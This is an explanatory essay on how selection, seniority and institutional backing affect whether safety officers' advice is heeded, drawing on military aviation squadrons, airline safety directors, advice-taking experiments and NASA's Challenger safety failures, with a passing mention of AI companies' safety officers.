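# Safety officers whose advice is heeded: selection, seniority and backing in high-hazard organisations and AI companies

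## What a safety officer is and why the advice may go unheeded

A safety officer advises those who run an operation on its hazards. The title varies. Banks have chief risk officers, air forces put safety officers into flying squadrons, and NASA keeps a chain of engineering, safety and medical officers separate from its programme managers. Anthropic, an AI company, has a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out its policy on catastrophic risk. In all these posts, somebody else runs the operation. The safety officer looks for ways it could go badly wrong and speaks up, and a manager usually decides what to do.

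An organisation can appoint a safety officer and carry on as before. Whether the officer's advice changes decisions may depend on whom the organisation picks, how much rank and experience that person has, and what happens to a manager who overrules them.

### Who decides and who advises

Line management is the chain of people who run the operation and answer for its output, from the shift supervisor up to the chief executive. Advisers, whom management textbooks call "staff", are outside that chain. The split makes sense because whoever answers for a result should have the authority to decide. But it leaves the decision to the people who feel the most production pressure, which is the pressure from schedule, cost and competition to reduce safety margins.

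Organisations give safety officers different powers when they disagree with a manager. The weakest is the right to offer an opinion, which the manager may ignore. Under mandatory consultation, the manager has to hear the officer before certain steps, such as restarting a plant after a fault, but can still go ahead. Some organisations also require written reasons for the decision. An approval right is stronger still, because the step may not go ahead without the consent of a named person or body. In practice the distinctions are less sharp, because an officer who can only advise but whom the chief executive always supports has something close to a veto, while a formal veto that nobody dares to use is worth little.

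### Selection, seniority and backing

Selection means choosing the officer for their knowledge, their judgement and their standing with the people doing the work. One recurring type in high-hazard work is the credible practitioner, whom operators respect for having done the same work well. Seniority is the officer's rank and length of experience. Institutional backing is the formal support for the post, which covers access to the organisation's leaders, a budget, staff, protected tenure and powers over decisions. Much of this backing depends on the reporting line, meaning who appoints, appraises, pays and can remove the officer, which varies considerably among industrial companies.

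An organisation can provide good selection, seniority or backing without the other two. It can choose a superb engineer but put them on a junior grade and let the plant manager write their appraisal, or it can give a seat at the executive table to a vice-president who has never worked a shift. More often, the three occur together, because a company that takes safety seriously tends to choose well, promote the person and protect the post. When advice is heeded in a particular case, it is therefore hard to tell whether the reason was selection, seniority, backing or the company's seriousness about safety.

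### How to tell whether anyone listened

Advice is heeded if it changes a decision, or if a manager overrules it openly and records the reasons. Overruling counts because safety officers can be wrong, and a manager who understands the warning, disagrees and signs the reasons has made proper use of an adviser.

Evidence of whether advice is heeded can therefore be found in decisions that differed from the manager's first proposal, written overrulings, and delays that the organisation accepted despite some disadvantage to itself. None of these measures is fully reliable. An officer who raises only what managers will accept can have a perfect record, and managers who expect an objection may fix the plan beforehand, leaving an observer with nothing to count.

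Still, some organisations have measured uptake directly. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a scheme to which pilots and others report errors and hazards in confidence. It has no legal or operational authority, so when a report points to a continuing danger, such as a defective navigation aid or an incorrect chart, its staff can only alert whoever is responsible. They had issued some 1,700 alerts and notices since 1976, and the response rate in 1994 was 65%. That figure doesn't show how many hazards were fixed, but it does measure whether people responded to the advice. British Airways followed cases further in its own scheme by giving each incident one of four labels, one of which marked cases where staff had identified a preventive measure that nobody had yet carried out.

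Accident counts are a much worse guide, mainly because serious accidents are rare. Reason reports that in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal airline accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 at the worst carriers to 1 in 11 million at the best. If the lower risk applies per flight, an airline making 500,000 flights a year should expect one fatal accident every 22 years. If its managers stopped listening to their safety staff and the risk doubled, the chance of going five years without a fatal accident would drop from about 80% to about 63%, so most likely nobody would notice anything wrong.

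Accident counts can also miss improvements. Reason cites a Swedish study, mainly of accidents to individual workers, in which a new incident-reporting scheme brought in more suggestions for remedies but the accident rate did not fall significantly. In a follow-up, after participants learned to recognise and interpret critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

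### Cold water and an empty gun

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, congressional staff who were checking NASA's plans to reform its safety office asked David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, how to design a safety organisation. Woods says the question took him completely by surprise. His answer became a chapter, Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, which is mostly about why managers stop listening to such organisations.

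Under production pressure, people working hard to meet urgent goals give up time and effort that would have gone to ongoing ones, such as safety. Margins shrink gradually, and the signs are spread across departments, each with an innocent explanation. An organisation like this needs someone to question its understanding of its risks, which Woods treats as a matter of skill as well as position. In research Woods cites, skilled weather forecasters start work by looking for the day's unsettled problem and investigate small discrepancies that usually turn out to be unimportant, while less skilled forecasters react to demands as they arise.

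When safety staff question how the organisation is managing its risks, they hold up work (the "cold water"). When line managers then ask what they should do instead, given their actual deadlines and budgets, the safety staff have little to offer (the "empty gun"). Managers learn that consulting safety staff brings delay and no help, and sideline them. After an accident, safety staff become bolder until the memory fades and production pressure takes over again. Woods thinks NASA went through this before both shuttle losses. The underlying paradox is that "safety investments are most important when least affordable".

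Woods's remedy is a safety organisation that meets four requirements:

- It is independent, with a voice among senior managers that challenges the usual assumptions about risk.
- It is involved in targeted everyday decisions. It might own the technical standards, grant waivers from them, take part in readiness reviews and help to define what counts as an anomaly.
- It is informed, because it actively finds out how the organisation is really operating and in which direction it is drifting.
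- It is informative, using what it learns, above all about the gap between work as managers imagine it and work as people do it, to decide where to intervene.

Woods says that these requirements conflict and that the best one can hope for is constructive tension. An independent safety chief with a voice at the top can be quite cut off from operations and so lack information about them. Involving the safety staff in operations gives them that information, but it also draws them into the normal decision-making they are there to question. Fresh views are unwelcome and seem to get in the way of a decision, so the more an adviser challenges senior managers, the less those managers may want to hear. Managers who see the safety staff as a threat can keep them away from real decisions and busy with "irrelevant counts". Woods also has little faith in accident totals, in line with the airline figures,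 and calls major accidents late indicators of a system that had already become brittle.

To preserve the tension, Woods proposes funding the safety organisation directly and independently of headquarters, and having people outside the normal chain of command choose its leaders and hold them to account. It should also control substantial resources of its own, so that it could, for instance, pay for new training in handling anomalies when it finds a weakness there. That would give it some power to act on what it finds. Nearly all of this concerns institutional backing, and the chapter has much less on what sort of person should lead the safety organisation.

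Woods wants the safety organisation to question line managers and help them, but not to take command. The chapter compares safety margins to a fishery, which each boat depletes a little for good short-term reasons. Woods draws on Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. She found that the usual remedy, a higher authority that forces everyone to hold back, works poorly, while several overlapping centres of authority can work well. The safety organisation would be one of these centres.

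All of this is a design proposal. Woods did not measure anything or compare organisations that have the four features with those that lack them. The chapter presents the claim that safety organisations succeed when they have these features as Woods's answer to the staffers. NASA's history fits the proposal, but this is weak evidence because the proposal was partly based on that history. The account of the conflict seems more reliable, since it follows from what the roles require.

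### Experiments on taking advice

Psychologists have measured something narrower: how far a person moves towards somebody else's opinion. In the standard set-up a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 100, hears an adviser's estimate of 200 and settles on 139 has given the advice a weight of 0.39. If both people are about equally well informed, a weight of 0.5 is sensible, because averaging two independent estimates usually cancels some of the error.

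*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved an average of 39% of the way from their own estimate towards the adviser's. They moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality, for example because the adviser was an expert. Bailey and colleagues also report that the advice's actual accuracy did not predict how far people moved, but this finding is shaky because they could code accuracy for only 35% of their results and left it out of the combined analysis. More hopefully for safety officers, people with a neutral adviser moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer but 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, and most judgements about hazards are uncertain.

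People can underuse good advice even when they know the adviser is good. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, studied this with 89 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. In the first experiment, participants learned each adviser's quality from feedback after every trial. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.36, although the advisers were on average as accurate as they were. Participants recognised that the most accurate adviser was better than themselves, and its advice raised their accuracy by 16 percentage points, but ideal use of that advice would have added another 12. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants their own accuracy and the adviser's, and participants still fell 10 points short of ideal use. Participants also gave too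 much weight to advisers who merely sounded confident.

Power makes people discount advice more, at least in the laboratory. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 254 adults estimated the value of coins in jars. Participants then wrote for a couple of minutes about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. After that they saw another person's estimates, which were the correct values to the nearest dollar. Those who had recalled having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, against 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking it and 0.26 for the meals group. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's. In a second experiment, in which 126 students estimated university tuition fees, the weights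 were 0.19 against 0.25.

Recalling an experience for two minutes is very different from running a refinery, but See and colleagues also surveyed 208 professionals and asked their coworkers how open each one was to advice. Those who reported more power were rated less open. The effect was small, and confidence again seemed to explain it. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) also attributes discounting to confidence in one's first judgement, combined with little trust in the advice.

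Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, reported that people who felt powerful discounted advice from experts as heavily as advice from novices. However, Gino helped collect the data for all four experiments, and journals have since retracted several of Gino's other papers over doubts about their data. The finding is better treated as unconfirmed until somebody else repeats the experiments.

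It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a safety officer and a plant manager. In 111 of the 129 datasets that Bailey and colleagues pooled, the advice came through a computer, and people met face to face in only two. Participants in a coin-jar experiment also don't have to keep working with the adviser or explain to a board why they ignored the advice. The direction of the effects is probably a safer guide than their size.

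### An invented example

Managers can also have a reason to ignore warnings without being biased. The following invented example uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

A manager is about to approve a test run and puts the chance of a serious hazard at 2%. An adviser reviews the plan. When a hazard is real, this adviser warns of it 80% of the time. How much a warning should worry the manager depends on how often the adviser also warns when nothing is wrong. Over 1,000 such runs, 20 of them hazardous, two advisers with different false-alarm rates would compare like this:

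| | Careful adviser | Jumpy adviser |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, as a share of safe runs | 10% | 40% |
| Warnings on the 20 hazardous runs | 16 | 16 |
| Warnings on the 980 safe runs | 98 | 392 |
| Chance that a warning is right | 16 in 114, about 14% | 16 in 408, about 4% |

If an accident costs 20 times as much as a halt, and every hazard nobody deals with leads to an accident, halting is worthwhile when the chance of a hazard is above 1 in 20, or 5%. The manager therefore halts when the careful adviser warns of a hazard but goes ahead when the jumpy one does, although both catch the same hazards.

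This manager is not being reckless, because always obeying the jumpy adviser would mean 408 halts to prevent 16 accidents that together cost only as much as 320 halts. The careful adviser prevents the same 16 accidents with 114 halts. Always obeying an adviser who prevents that many accidents is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below about 31%.

The manager, however, has to guess the adviser's false-alarm rate, and will reject the advice of a careful adviser they mistake for a jumpy one. Selection could matter a great deal here, because the manager will presume that a credible practitioner can tell a real problem from a noisy gauge. Rank might create the same presumption, whether or not the person deserves it.

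Ordinary discounting can also keep a careful adviser from stopping a run. If the manager moves only 39% of the way from 2% to 14%, the estimate reaches 6.7%, which is still high enough to halt the run. If the manager moves only 19% of the way, the figure for people who had just recalled having power, the estimate reaches 4.3% and the run goes ahead. The laboratory experiments used coin jars rather than test runs, so this shows only that a gap of the size they found could be enough to change a decision.

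Institutional backing instead leaves the manager's estimate unchanged and adds to the burden of overruling the adviser. Suppose a manager who goes ahead against advice must write out the reasons and defend them to the board, and that this trouble is equivalent to 0.4 of a halt. After a warning from the jumpy adviser, the expected loss from going ahead is now 20 × 0.04 + 0.4, or about 1.2 halts, against 1 for stopping. The manager therefore stops while still believing that there is probably no hazard, which is wasteful on the figures given.

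Backing helps when the manager gives accidents too little weight. Suppose a halt counts in full against the manager, but an accident counts only five times as much because it may come years later, under a different manager. The manager will then stop only if the chance of a hazard is above 20%, and even after the careful adviser's warning it is only 14%. If overruling the adviser carries the same penalty of 0.4 halts, going ahead counts as 5 × 0.14 + 0.4, or 1.1 halts, so the manager stops. For the jumpy adviser's warning the total is only 0.6, so the manager still goes ahead. If the officer had an approval right, the manager would no longer make this decision, and the officer's false alarms would determine how often the operation stopped unnecessarily.

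## Military squadrons and airlines

A squadron is the basic unit of military flying, typically about a dozen aircraft and the people who fly and maintain them. A commanding officer is responsible for everything the squadron does, with an executive officer as deputy. In the US Navy, department heads under them run the main functions. The operations officer plans the flying, the maintenance officer keeps the aircraft fit to fly, and another department head handles safety. Operations and maintenance are line functions because they produce the squadron's output, which is flights in working aircraft. The safety officer advises the commanding officer and normally also flies.

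Commanders make the decisions about risk. Before a flight, National Guard helicopter crews fill in a worksheet covering factors such as the weather, the mission and the crew's experience, according to *National Guard Helicopters* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. The greater the overall risk, the more senior the officer who must approve the flight. A safety officer who disagrees has to persuade someone in that chain of command.

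### The Navy's two safety posts

The Navy divides safety work between two people, according to the *Safety Department* web page of Training Air Wing Six, a flying-training wing in Florida. The safety officer is a senior naval aviator and the principal safety adviser to the commodore, who commands the wing. The aviation safety officer, a graduate of the Navy's aviation safety course, runs the safety programme for flying and maintenance and encourages people to report what goes wrong. In a squadron, the safety officer's counterpart is the head of the safety department, typically a lieutenant commander, a middle rank.

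The Marine Corps follows the Navy's aviation safety rules. It treats aviation safety officer as an extra qualification for people who already fly or operate drones. To earn it, they must pass the safety course at Pensacola, according to MOS Roadmap's *7596*, an unofficial guide to Marine job codes. Semper Admin Portal's *Aviation Safety Program*, a reference guide for Marine units, sets out the other conditions. The commanding officer must appoint the safety officer in writing, give them direct access, and not treat the job as a side duty for somebody junior. The safety officer can recommend a stand-down (a pause in flying to deal with safety), but the commanding officer decides. The two should meet at least weekly.

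The guide also lists mistakes squadrons make with the appointment. Some choose a person too junior to influence aircrew or mechanics, or let other officers filter what reaches the commanding officer. Others give the safety officer as much flying as everybody else, which leaves little time for safety, or forget to book the successor on the course before the incumbent leaves. There are no figures for how often this happens. The guide's details also need checking against the rule. It cites a Navy instruction numbered 3750.1B, whereas Leavitt (2018), testifying to Congress for the Navy, named the 3750.6 series. It also places the course at the Naval Postgraduate School instead of Pensacola.

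A safety officer can have direct access to the person in charge without reporting to them. The page on *The Safety Officer* in an older Navy training manual for ships gives the post department-head status and direct access to the captain on safety matters, but places it administratively under the executive officer. An officer in that position can always raise safety concerns with the captain, but may still depend for their next job on the people they criticise.

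### A post on the way to command

A 2023 opinion article in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine, argued that the Navy's career system weakens squadron safety departments. Lieutenant commanders typically run safety before they move to operations or maintenance. They want to be in one of those later jobs when they receive their competitive fitness report, in which the commanding officer ranks them against their peers. The officer ranked first is on the path to command. Command selection boards are unlikely to pick an officer who receives that report while running safety.

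This can happen even when everyone thinks safety is important. A commanding officer who wants the best lieutenant commander to get a command will move that person to operations or maintenance in time for the ranking and give safety to the newest department head. The safety officer may then have to challenge a more experienced operations officer whose job they hope to have next.

The article proposes that squadrons assign senior, highly competitive lieutenant commanders to safety and stop treating it as an entry-level post. The Navy might even make safety the job officers move up to after operations or maintenance. Someone who has run the flight schedule knows where a squadron is tempted to cut corners, and the operations officer can't easily dismiss them as someone who has never had to meet a schedule. The admiral in charge of naval air forces (the "Air Boss") would need to back the change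 openly, so that selection boards gave a top ranking in safety the same weight as one in operations.

Commanding officers would also need a way to judge safety work. The article suggests safety assessments, surveys of the squadron's culture, the number of hazard reports and the number of articles written for the Navy's safety magazine, and treats mishaps alone as a poor measure. Some of these measures are close to what Woods called "irrelevant counts". An officer competing for the top ranking could collect many trivial hazard reports while avoiding an important argument with the commanding officer.

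The article gives no promotion rates for former safety heads and doesn't compare squadrons that had strong safety heads with those that had weak ones. It quotes an admiral's estimate that human error causes 85% of naval flight mishaps, but we can't tell from this how many of those errors a better safety officer would have prevented. Its account of the incentives is more convincing than the effect on accidents that it implies, because naval officers reading the magazine would know which jobs lead to command.

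It is unclear whether the Navy has since changed how it fills the post. Its accident record has not improved. According to AVweb's *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (2026), the Navy had 16 Class A aviation mishaps in the fiscal year to September 2026, the most since 2014, when it had 17. Class A is the most serious category and covers deaths, permanent total disability, destroyed aircraft and damage of at least $2.5 million. The Navy has not named a single cause, and the total includes drones and accidents on the ground. Numbers this small also vary by chance. If the Navy averaged 12 such mishaps a year, it would still have 16 or more in about one year out of six.

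### A major among colonels

James Albright, a former US Air Force pilot, gives a more encouraging account in an online guide for new safety officers. In 1994 he was chief of safety of the 89th Airlift Wing, which flew senior officials from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. The wing commander's staff were seven group commanders, all colonels, and Albright, a major two ranks below them. The wing had designed his post so that if he couldn't settle a problem with the operations staff or their group commander, he could go to the wing commander without breaking the chain of command.

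Albright had a staff of ten, with a member from each flying squadron, and asked each of them what worried them at night. The pilot from the Boeing 707 squadron said the squadron was flying its three smaller 707s nearly 20,000 pounds overweight. The squadron justified this with a waiver request it had sent to Boeing twenty years earlier, but nobody could produce Boeing's approval. Boeing had refused the request, and it told Albright that the practice was dangerous.

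The squadron and the operations staff would not change it. They argued that the mission was too important, that nothing bad had happened in twenty years, and that the White House would be furious if the aircraft lost range. When Albright raised the matter at the wing commander's staff meeting, the operations group commander said he had called Boeing himself and been reassured. Afterwards he wouldn't tell Albright whom he had spoken to.

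Albright then asked Boeing for a letter signed by a vice-president or higher, and took the letter he got to the wing commander. He pointed out that if an aircraft crashed with the US vice-president on board, Boeing would readily say that the wing had exceeded the published limits. The wing commander stopped the practice. The White House protested, but backed down when it heard that the restriction came from the aircraft's limits. Members of the squadron predicted that Albright's career at Andrews was over, but the wing commander endorsed him at the next promotion board, and he became a lieutenant colonel.

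Albright's advice was clearly heeded, and his rank had little to do with it. Access let him take the dispute past the colonel who had rejected the warning. His staff gave him information that the wing's leaders lacked or had stopped noticing, which fits Woods's recommendation that a safety organisation be both independent and informed. But access alone got him only a hearing. At the staff meeting, it was a major's word against a colonel's until a document from the manufacturer settled the dispute.

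Albright says many other organisations put layers between the safety officer and the boss. The officer may not get through them, because the organisation may have picked someone with little seniority or few friends. In his experience, most safety officers avoid attention, do just enough paperwork to make a problem go away, and wait for another job, and their colleagues come to see them as ineffectual.

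A squadron could also lose a safety officer because he was good at the job. In the Hawaii squadron where Albright first served as a safety officer, a talented and popular instructor pilot had made the post prominent, then left after a year because other offices wanted him. The next safety officer also stayed a year, and Albright slightly less. So the post helped careers in that squadron, contrary to the Navy complaint.

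### Flying and safety work compete for time

In *The Aviation Safety Officer*, Brigadier General David Francis, then the US Army's director of safety, argues for choosing safety officers who still do the dangerous work. He thinks that besides running inspections and monitoring programmes, they should be present at the riskiest points of an operation, such as flights on moonless nights or refuelling close to the fighting. A safety officer who leads flights with night-vision goggles or plans missions can see hazards as they arise and give the commander better advice. Francis suggests that commanders consider a seasoned aviator, because a young officer fresh from the safety course has "book sense" but may know little about tactical flying.

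This is a strong argument for appointing a credible practitioner, and NASA has also favoured such people, giving safety posts to former pilots. But it is one senior officer's opinion, and Francis does not compare units. The argument also depends on the safety officer having time for both jobs.

The National Guard, whose members mostly serve part-time, had 298 helicopter accidents outside combat from fiscal year 2012 to 2021, according to a GAO review. About 45 were serious, and 28 Guard members died. Most of the accidents came from human error, including overconfidence, poor communication and failure to follow training standards.

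Safety officers told GAO that their role was typically part-time. They spent almost all their duty time during the week flying, and could do some safety work only on the weekends when the whole unit trained. They had little time to analyse hazards, talk to crews about particular aircraft or check the quality of accident reports. "They will not let you just be the safety guy," one person told the auditors. At Army Guard aviation facilities the post is full-time, but all three safety officers GAO interviewed there also held another role in the unit.

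Flying time was scarce. The Army Guard calculated that a helicopter pilot needs at least 6.77 hours a month, and in 2021 its Black Hawk pilots averaged 6.53. At one of the facilities GAO studied, full-time pilots flew 13.1 hours a month and part-timers 3.3. A part-time safety officer who stopped flying to do more safety work could lose the proficiency that Francis values, and the unit would lose a pilot. One Air Guard wing had a full-time chief of safety and another a part-time one, but neither had the two flight safety officers its staffing table called for. Filling those posts could mean taking aviators out of a flying squadron.

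GAO interviewed people in a small selection of units, so the findings may not hold for the whole Guard. They also don't show that part-time safety officers caused accidents. Neither the Army Guard nor the Air Guard had analysed whether using full-time rather than part-time safety officers made a difference.

GAO recommended that both services assess the workload and staffing of their safety personnel. The Air Force satisfied GAO with a March 2023 review, which confirmed that all three Air Guard helicopter units had funding for full-time safety staff. The Army planned a staffing study that it expected to finish by September 2028, five and a half years after the report, and GAO still lists that recommendation as open.

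The auditors also tried to find out whether the Army acted on advice from accident investigations. From 2017 to 2021, investigations of eight Army Guard helicopter accidents led to 22 recommendations for the whole Army. The responsible offices agreed with 16 and disagreed with six, perhaps legitimately. But the Army's safety centre could not tell GAO whether anyone had carried out the 16, because it did not track that.

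### Safety at the top of the armed forces

Congress created the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety in 2019 to find out why military aircraft were crashing so often in peacetime operations. Its *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) put the losses from fiscal year 2013 to 2020 at 224 lives, 186 aircraft and $11.6 billion. The commissioners met thousands of aviators and mechanics, who complained of fatigue, too little flying and too much paperwork. One Army pilot estimated that flying was 5% of the job.

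The commission also found that promotion depended more on these extra duties than on flying or maintaining aircraft, a broader version of the complaint in *Proceedings*. If the services undervalue even flying in promotions, they will probably undervalue safety posts too, unless somebody deliberately protects them.

Senior leaders' attention to safety was inconsistent. In 2003 the Department of Defense set up a council to oversee safety, chaired by an under secretary and due to meet every quarter. It lost the support of senior leaders and did not meet from fiscal year 2010 until July 2018. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety described a "seesaw pattern", in which the services act vigorously after a major accident and then move on. Woods saw a similar cycle at NASA. The commission proposed a Joint Safety Council that would report to the deputy secretary of defense and consist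 mainly of the services' safety chiefs and other representatives.

Progress was slow. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon still had no top leader assigned to help lower-level safety officials prevent accidents, according to Defense One's *As More Aviation Accidents Pile Up, Key Safety Recommendations Remain Undone* (2022). By the 2024 budget year, the rate of the most serious accidents was 55% higher than four years before, according to The Independent's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025). The council was set up, however, and in May 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that it had brought the council and the services together in a new task force on accidents, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*.

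By then an Army helicopter had been involved in the deadliest US air accident in more than two decades. On 29 January 2025 a Black Hawk collided with an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, and all 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, listed several contributing factors, including that the Army had not fully implemented a safety management system, which is a set of routines for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedies work. The NTSB concluded that such a system should have caught the danger from helicopters flying above the permitted altitude on the routes around Washington.

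NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* lists eight recommendations to the Army and 33 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil regulator. The board also called for independent audits of how well safety management systems perform, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (2026) by ALPA, the airline pilots' union. By October 2026 the board was pleased with the Army's progress on seven of its eight recommendations.

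WHDH's *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision* reports that the Army's own investigation spread responsibility broadly across the service. Tim Lilley, a former Black Hawk pilot whose son was the airliner's first officer, asked who had made the decisions that allowed the risks to persist. That question can be answered when a manager who overrules a warning records the reasons. The public findings do not show whether any safety officer had warned of this hazard, so the collision is better evidence about the Army's system than about the people in its safety posts.

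### The airline director of safety

US law requires airlines to have a director of safety. Flight Safety Foundation's *Consensus on Need for FAA Guidance* (2000) recounts how this rule took more than twenty years to adopt. In 1972 the NTSB recommended that every commuter airline appoint a qualified safety officer. The FAA replied the next year that it would make the director of operations responsible instead, the person such an officer would need to question. In 1979 it said that its rules for managers made a separate post unnecessary. Commuter airlines then had 14 fatal accidents between December 1991 and January 1994. In December 1995 the FAA published a rule requiring the post at all airlines operating under Part 121 of its regulations, which from then on covered most scheduled passenger flights, including those of many commuter airlines.

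The director of safety had to be qualified through training, experience and expertise, a general requirement that applied to all the managers. The rule was more specific about other posts. A new director of operations needed the highest grade of pilot's certificate, three recent years in a supervisory role and three recent years as a captain. The requirements for the chief pilot, the director of maintenance and the chief inspector were just as specific.

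Some airlines wanted no change. Samoa Air said that extra managers were a burden for a carrier with three or fewer aircraft. Another small airline, Inter Island, thought that any line pilot with six months' experience would do, as long as the job did not go to the chief pilot or the director of operations. That would have given the safety officer some independence from management but less seniority. The pilots' union wanted the FAA to write qualifications into the rule, but the FAA saw no evidence that airlines were failing to comply.

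The dispute over the safety director's access to top management was about how firmly to require it. The NTSB wanted the director to be independent of operations and in direct contact with the highest levels of management. NTSB member John Goglia explained that airline departments hardly talked to each other below the very top, so a safety director placed lower down would see only part of the company. In October 1999 the union and two airline associations agreed on wording under which the director would have extensive operational experience, be separate from other departments and report directly to the chief executive.

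The FAA's bulletin the following month adopted much of this but added "to the greatest extent possible" to the passage on independence and the chief executive. It asked for extensive operational experience and any one of six formal credentials, including a commercial pilot's certificate, a mechanic's certificate or three years as an airline supervisor. Compliance was voluntary. Jim Hall, the NTSB's chairman, still wanted the FAA to define the post properly. He told the Flight Safety Foundation that some airlines had built comprehensive safety programmes while others lagged behind, and that no safety officer could make a difference unless the airline acted on what that officer found.

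US rules still require a full-time director of safety at these airlines, although the FAA can approve a different arrangement for a particular carrier. In 2015 the FAA added a requirement for a safety management system. Each airline must now name an accountable executive, who controls its money and staff and has ultimate responsibility for safety. It must also designate managers who regularly report to that executive on the system's performance. These reports give safety information a formal route to the top, but the executive doesn't have to agree with them.

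Airline safety improved greatly after safety directors became compulsory, but so much else changed that nobody can say how much they contributed. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety credits an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate by 2007 to a joint programme in which government and industry pooled safety data and acted on it. Many airlines had also appointed safety directors before they had to, which makes any comparison of the years before and after the rule less clear.

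Formal safety posts can also fail completely. Voss (2012), in *Company Authority Gradient*, describes small operators, often in Asia, Africa and the former Soviet Union, where good staff had set up proper safety systems but the owner ignored them. Owners ordered pilots to overload aircraft or fly with expired licences, and immediately fired any pilot or operations officer who objected. Voss, then head of the Flight Safety Foundation, relied on stories he heard often and did not count cases. He thought that corporate governance would restrain such behaviour at big airlines, but that regulators elsewhere had reason to ignore it because many owners had political influence.

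### Challenging the person who decides your promotion

A squadron commander can't dismiss an officer from the service for giving unwelcome advice, but can write an appraisal that ends the officer's hopes of command. A safety officer who will move on in a year or two, and needs a good appraisal to do so, might therefore keep quiet.

Albright's promotion shows that this doesn't always happen, but it is a weaker counterexample than it looks. He angered the 707 squadron and the operations group commander, while the man who endorsed him was their superior and had just learned of a danger that could have ended his own career. An officer who thinks the commander's own plan is unsafe has nobody in the unit to appeal to. There is also a selection effect, since officers whose careers ended over such a dispute are less likely to write guides to the job.

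Albright's time in Hawaii is a closer test. The squadron's leaders insisted that crews run each engine up for 30 seconds before shutting it down. Albright used a safety meeting to show that the procedure was left over from an aircraft with a different engine valve and that their own aircraft didn't need it. The commander called him in for a talk about the chain of command, and the squadron dropped the procedure the next day. Albright moved to a job at wing level soon afterwards. But the squadron gave up nothing by dropping the run-up. A commander would have found it much harder to accept cancelling a mission or grounding aircraft before an inspection.

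Rotation has mixed effects. The overweight flights had gone on for twenty years. A wing that changes its chief of safety every two years would have had ten in that time, all of whom either never heard about the practice or failed to stop it. Yet a newcomer's question brought it to light. A permanent safety officer would have had more time to find the problem, but might also have got used to it.

The remedy proposed in *Proceedings*, letting safety officers earn the top ranking, would attract better officers, who would bring more experience to any argument with operations. But it would also sharpen the conflict of interest, because they would have more to lose by annoying the commanding officer who awards the ranking than they do now, when an ambitious officer can regard a year in safety as one that doesn't count.

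A squadron could keep the benefit by having someone outside it, such as the wing's safety chief, write part of the safety officer's appraisal. Albright's position was similar in effect, because the man who judged him did not run the operation Albright was criticising. But an outsider would see less of the officer's daily work and might judge the officer by counting reports. The commanding officer would also still assign the next job within the squadron, so a safety officer who hoped to run operations would still have a reason to be careful.

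## NASA's safety organisation before and after the shuttle losses

At NASA, whole safety offices depended for their budgets on the programmes they were checking, much as a squadron safety officer depends on the commander for an appraisal. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with a crew of seven. After each loss, investigators asked what the safety staff had been doing, and NASA then reorganised its safety posts. Disputes over a shuttle launch in 2006 and over Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024 give some idea of how well the later changes worked.

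### Challenger and the missing safety staff

Challenger broke up just over a minute after launch, when hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The rubber O-rings meant to seal the joint worked badly in the cold. The night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had joined a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and argued against launching, but their own managers overruled them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference. The Mission Management Team, which made the key decisions during the countdown, had no safety representative either.

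The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noticed that witnesses testified for many hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff. It titled its chapter on those staff "The Silent Safety Program". At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Most of the safety groups at the Kennedy Space Center reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for flight. After NASA declared the shuttle "operational", Marshall's safety workforce shrank while the number of flights rose.

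These offices had also missed a trend in their own records. On the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one case of damage or leakage at the O-rings in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had some. Nobody analysed the trend. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the commission that his staff had the data and that, properly assembled, it "just jumps off the page at you". They also kept labelling the joint in problem reports as having a working backup seal, although NASA had decided in 1982 that it did not. A safety representative at the teleconference might therefore have had little to add.

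One of the failures began in 1983, when the head of safety at the Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle programme, submitted a change to the reporting rules. After the change, project offices such as Marshall's no longer had to tell the programme's managers about most flight-safety problems and trends. The safety head later said he had wanted to streamline the system.

The commission thought that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. That is plausible, but the Thiokol engineers gave a clear warning that night and it didn't stop the launch. Better analysis might have persuaded managers earlier, when a delay would have been less awkward, but it would not have given anyone in safety the power to insist on one.

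### Columbia and the price of safety advice

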